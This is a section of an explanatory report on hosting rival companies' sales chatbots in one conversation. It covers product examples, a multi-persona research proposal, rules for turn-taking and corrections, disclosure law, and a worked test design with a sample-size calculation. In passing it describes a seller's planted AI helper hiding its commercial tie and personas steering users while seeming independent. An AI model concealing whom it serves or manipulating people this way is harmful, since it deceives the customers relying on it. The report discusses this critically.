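People trusted the opposing bot significantly less than either of the others, but opinions changed most often with that bot. A supplier that judged its bot by trust ratings alone might therefore remove the version that changed the most minds. The evidence on opinions is weaker than the evidence on trust, because the opposing bot's lead over the agreeing one was not statistically significant and becoming unsure counted as a change. About a third of people changed their position even when the bot agreed with everything they said, so some of the changes had little to do with being contradicted.

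The experiment's trust scores are hard to apply to rival bots. The questionnaire included questions about whether the advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda, and a bot that always argues one side is bound to score badly on those. Participants also completed it only after a further discussion with a research assistant, who disagreed with them too.

The opposing bot was set up to contradict whatever the user currently thought, so it switched sides when users came to agree with it. One participant called it unreliable for this reason. A supplier's bot would keep recommending the same supplier, which might make it look more consistent but no less biased.

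Above all, nobody in the experiment met two bots at once. The woman choosing a supplier may have no opinion for either bot to oppose, and the bots would mostly contradict each other. Together they might give her something like the balanced bot's two-sided answer, but she could still distrust each one. Song and colleagues suggest giving each viewpoint its own bot, so that none has to change sides, but they haven't tested whether people would trust such a pair.

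## Putting several organisations' bots in one chat: design choices, disclosure and testing

Giving each viewpoint its own bot now takes little engineering. Several products let AI systems from competing companies answer in one conversation, and ChatGPT has begun to host companies' own sales bots. But no major product seems to put two sellers' bots in the same chat yet. The first to do so will have to set the chat's rules mostly by inference, and should test them before launch.

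### Products that mix companies' bots

Quora's Poe service gives people access to many companies' models. Mah (2024), in *Poe Unveils Multi-bot Chat Feature*, reported that users could question Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, compare its reply with GPT-4's in one click, and call other bots into the chat by name. Poe added group chats in November 2025. These can include any combination of AI models and user-made bots (Dataconomy, *you can now use gpt 5 and claude together*, 2025), and a user can invite up to 200 other people (Jones, *Introducing group chat for all poe users*).

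Workplace software has moved the same way. Members of a Slack channel can add agents from outside companies and call on one by typing @ and its name. Slack's owner, Salesforce, lists OpenAI, Google and Perplexity among the companies bringing agents to the app. On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, users can give the same task to GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and compare the solutions, according to GitHub's *Pick your agent*. They can then ask any of the three for further work by commenting on a proposed change, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

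Although OpenAI and Anthropic compete for these programmers' money, each agent's job is to solve the programmer's problem, and nothing suggests that Claude has instructions to talk anyone out of using Codex.

ChatGPT has the opposite arrangement, with bots that sell but don't share a chat. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Business Agents followed on 10 November, starting with eligible online shops and services in the United States. When a business appears in one of ChatGPT's answers, the user can open its profile and chat with its agent. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels that chat and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Two shops' agents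 therefore can't reply to each other.

The messaging app Telegram comes closest to allowing a chat between rival bots. Since May 2026, users have been able to tag any AI bot that supports the feature in any private or group chat, according to Telegram's announcement *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*. If two electricity suppliers built such bots, a customer could bring both into one chat. However, a guest bot can read only the message that tags it and the replies to that message, so it would miss an offer its rival had made earlier.

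Bots that belong to a Telegram group can receive more. According to Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, a bot normally gets another bot's message only if the message addresses it with a command or replies directly to something it wrote. To receive other bots' messages without being addressed, a bot needs a special mode and either administrator status or a more open privacy setting. The second supplier's bot would need this access to notice a misleading price and object unprompted.

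A designer can make one model look like several companies or speakers by giving it several names and characters, as in the group chat for construction workers. In ChatGPT's group chats, the other participants are people. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) describes a pilot in which a user could add up to 20 others to a conversation with ChatGPT, and reports that most users so far preferred talking to AI one-on-one.

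### A research agenda for several voices

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (October 2026), Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues propose that chatbots routinely answer in several voices. They argue that a single confident answer discourages people from thinking, narrows their political views and hides the variety of human values. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher give competing answers side by side, and the user has to weigh them.

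They call this a multi-persona interface and say the personas typically share one underlying model. They distinguish it from a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents divide up a task. By these definitions, the two charity bots were personas of a single model, even though they spoke for rival organisations.

The proposal is a narrative review with no new data. Much of its evidence concerns the harms of single chatbots, such as their tendency to flatter users, and gives little indication of whether extra voices would help. Ghosh and colleagues base the remedy partly on game design, noting, for instance, that role-playing games in which one player controls a group typically have three to five active characters. They also cite an experiment with 94 university students in which those whose chatbot asked probing questions got higher marks on research projects, though the researchers acknowledge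 that this chatbot had only one voice.

Ghosh and colleagues discuss two studies of several AI voices at once. One found that AI agents with different roles produced more original ideas when they discussed a problem, but it did not measure the effect on people. The other is Song and colleagues' experiment with one, three and five bots. All the bots in a group took the same side and used the same arguments, so the experiment tested pressure from a united group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the bots as having "distinct stances" and treat the result as a sign that several voices can broaden the views people encounter. Later, they do treat the experiment as a test of group pressure, when they warn that a uniform set of personas could make people conform.

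Their proposed studies would help fill the gap by varying the number, diversity and presentation of the voices, comparing each version with an ordinary single-voice chatbot, and following varied groups of users over time. One reason they want long studies is persona fatigue, their term for users learning to predict a persona's objections and ignore them. This could happen faster with a supplier's bot, since users can predict its recommendation from the first message.

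Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a designer could use speakers that seem independent to steer people towards one conclusion, as a seller could with a planted ally. Rival bots make this less likely because each organisation wants a different outcome. But whoever chooses the organisations could still leave out a cheaper third supplier.

### Setting the rules of the conversation

The charity pilot would be little help to a price-comparison site that wanted to host the two electricity suppliers' bots, because Yoon and colleagues used only one speaking order, one word limit and one rule for staying silent. For most of these choices, the only direct evidence about rival bots is a few participants' remarks.

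The site first needs a speaking order. An AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second. Human customers might do the same, but this is an inference. Choosing the first speaker at random for each customer would at least treat the suppliers equally. Alternating the order within a chat would let each bot speak last some of the time, but one person in the pilot said a fixed order was "good to follow". Choosing the order at random for each customer and keeping it throughout the chat seems a reasonable starting point.

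There is slightly more reason to have the bots answer one at a time than all at once. In the pilot, simultaneous replies made one participant lose concentration, and nearly all the CommunityBots users, who dealt with one bot at a time, could tell the bots apart. Neither finding comes from a comparison of the two formats. Simultaneous replies also prevent the bots from correcting each other immediately, because neither has seen the other's answer. If the bots take turns, the first should get a short reply after the second has spoken, so that both can respond to their rival.

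The evidence is strongest for message length, though it comes only from chats with one bot. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it persuaded people less. This suggests, but doesn't show, that a supplier with a longer word allowance would persuade people more than one with a shorter allowance. An equal limit is an easy precaution. A tight limit could discourage corrections, so the site could allow, for example, 50 words for an answer and a separate 25 for a correction, though nobody has tested this.

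The pilot's silence rule would work badly for the electricity suppliers because it often kept one bot from correcting the other. Economic models suggest that customers learn more when sellers can reveal facts about each other, but this is theory, not a finding about chatbots. The site could let a bot speak when the customer addresses it or when it can cite a document to correct a claim about prices or terms.

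The bots would then be addressing each other, at least briefly. In the debate experiments, people were better at keeping a right answer when a second AI opposed the first. Early research on computers found that people considered it unfriendly for one computer to criticise another. Applying either result to suppliers' bots is an inference. Two bots can also go on answering each other forever. Telegram recommends that developers filter out repeated messages, limit how often a bot can post and set a maximum length for exchanges. Limiting each bot to one correction, after which both wait for the customer, would prevent an endless exchange and leave her less to read.

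### What the law requires bots to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires very little disclosure from chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The notice must be clear and come no later than a person's first interaction with the chatbot. A provider is, broadly, a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name.

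Article 50 does not require a chatbot to say which organisation it speaks for, what that organisation earns from a sale or which model it runs on. Robin, the first supplier's planted helper, could comply by introducing itself as "an AI helper for people moving house".

Other EU laws do apply to the organisation. The E-Commerce Directive requires online commercial messages to be recognisable as such and to make clear on whose behalf they are sent. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hidden commercial intent as misleading and forbids traders to pose as consumers. Hiding Robin's connection with the supplier would probably break these rules. Since October 2025, EU rules have also required political advertisements to name their sponsor, which presumably covers a bot that a party uses to win votes. These EU laws don't apply to a supplier that sells only in Britain, but British consumer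 law also forbids traders to pose as consumers.

Platforms can set stricter conditions. According to Constantin, OpenAI requires Business Agents to say that they are AI, keep prices accurate, avoid pressure tactics and get the user's explicit approval before making a purchase or sharing personal data. These are company rules, so OpenAI can change them. OpenAI also gives verified businesses a blue check to confirm which business is speaking. Customers might read the check as a sign that the bot's claims are true, so the comparison site should find out how people interpret such a badge before using one.

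### Wording the labels

Legal disclosure may not be enough to make customers cautious. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not change how many people chose a promoted book by a statistically significant amount. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings, which named the side the bot favoured, did weaken its influence. Both findings are direct evidence only about a single bot, so it is an inference that a specific label would work better than a vague one when two bots are present.

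The comparison site could therefore put each supplier's name on every message and add a line such as "This bot recommends only its own company's tariffs." The site should also disclose its own interest, because if one supplier pays it a larger commission, the customer has a reason to doubt the rules of the chat as well as the bots.

Deciding what to tell customers is harder when both bots run on the same model. No experiment has tested the effect of disclosing a shared model. Judging by Harkins and Petty's committee experiment, it would make customers give less weight to agreement between the bots, as they should. But some customers might conclude that the bots' disagreement is fake, even though the suppliers want different outcomes. A label could say, "These bots work for competing companies but use the same AI model, so they may make the same mistakes." The site could show it to half of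 its test users and compare how far each half believes a claim that both bots make.

### A test with swapped names

Before launch, the site can test the chat with two invented suppliers, so that participants have not heard of them and the language model's training data contains nothing about them.

The suppliers, here called Larkmoor and Wendale, offer the two winter tariffs from the earlier example, which cost £630 and £620. Every participant sees both sets of terms and gets a bonus that shrinks as the bill they choose grows. The site then randomly assigns each person to one of seven groups.

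| Group | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Larkmoor, £630 tariff | Wendale, £620 tariff |
| B | Wendale, £620 tariff | Larkmoor, £630 tariff |
| C | Wendale, £630 tariff | Larkmoor, £620 tariff |
| D | Larkmoor, £620 tariff | Wendale, £630 tariff |
| E | Bot selling the £630 tariff | None |
| F | Bot selling the £620 tariff | None |
| G | None | None |

Across groups A to D, each name appears equally often with each tariff and in each position. If participants still choose Larkmoor clearly more than half the time, its tariff and its place in the order can't be the reason. In groups E and F, half the participants see the bot under each name. Group G shows what people choose from the written terms alone.

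The site should take four measurements:

- **Choice:** which supplier the participant picks, before and after the chat.
- **Trust:** a questionnaire rating for each bot separately.
- **Reliance:** which tariff the participant thinks is cheaper over the winter, before and after the chat. This also shows whether people follow a bot when it is right.
- **Recall:** which bot made each of several claims from the chat. Someone guessing between two bots would get about half right, so a score near 50% would mean that the names and colours had failed.

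The recall questions would be worth repeating a few weeks later, because Hovland and Weiss thought their readers had stopped connecting what they remembered with its source.

The site's operators should also read the conversations, because identical instructions produced one pushy charity bot and one gentler one. The test chats should last as long as real ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models drifted noticeably from their assigned persona within about eight turns. Newer models may follow their instructions for longer, but a bot that stops representing its supplier would spoil the comparison.

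A test with invented names can't measure the effect of a company's reputation. To measure that, the site would have to repeat the test with the real suppliers' names and ask participants beforehand what they think of each company.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the site wants to detect a 60–40 preference for one supplier over an even split. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

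*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

The numerator is about 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, so the test needs about 194 people. A test with 20 participants, as in the charity pilot, has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting such a preference.

Because of the swapping, the same sample can be used to test separately whether one name, one speaking position or one tariff attracts more than half the choices. Rounding the sample up to 196 puts 49 people in each of groups A to D.

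Comparing two groups takes more people than comparing one group with a fixed even split, because chance affects both groups' results. The site needs about 388 people per group to distinguish a group in which 60% choose a tariff from one in which 50% do. For this purpose it can pool groups A to D into one group of 388. With 388 more in each of E, F and G, the whole test needs 1,552 people. Groups of this size are also large enough to detect a difference in average trust of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two of them. If the site makes three main comparisons and tightens its significance threshold to allow for them, it needs about 517 people per group.

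Measuring how much a rival weakens a bot takes even more people. Suppose a bot on its own raises its tariff's share from 50% to 60%, and adding a rival halves that gain, leaving the share at 55%. Detecting the drop from 60% to 55% would take about 1,534 people in each group, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A site with a small budget could start with the 196 people in groups A to D to test whether speaking order makes a large difference, but this would not show whether customers choose better with the bots than without them.
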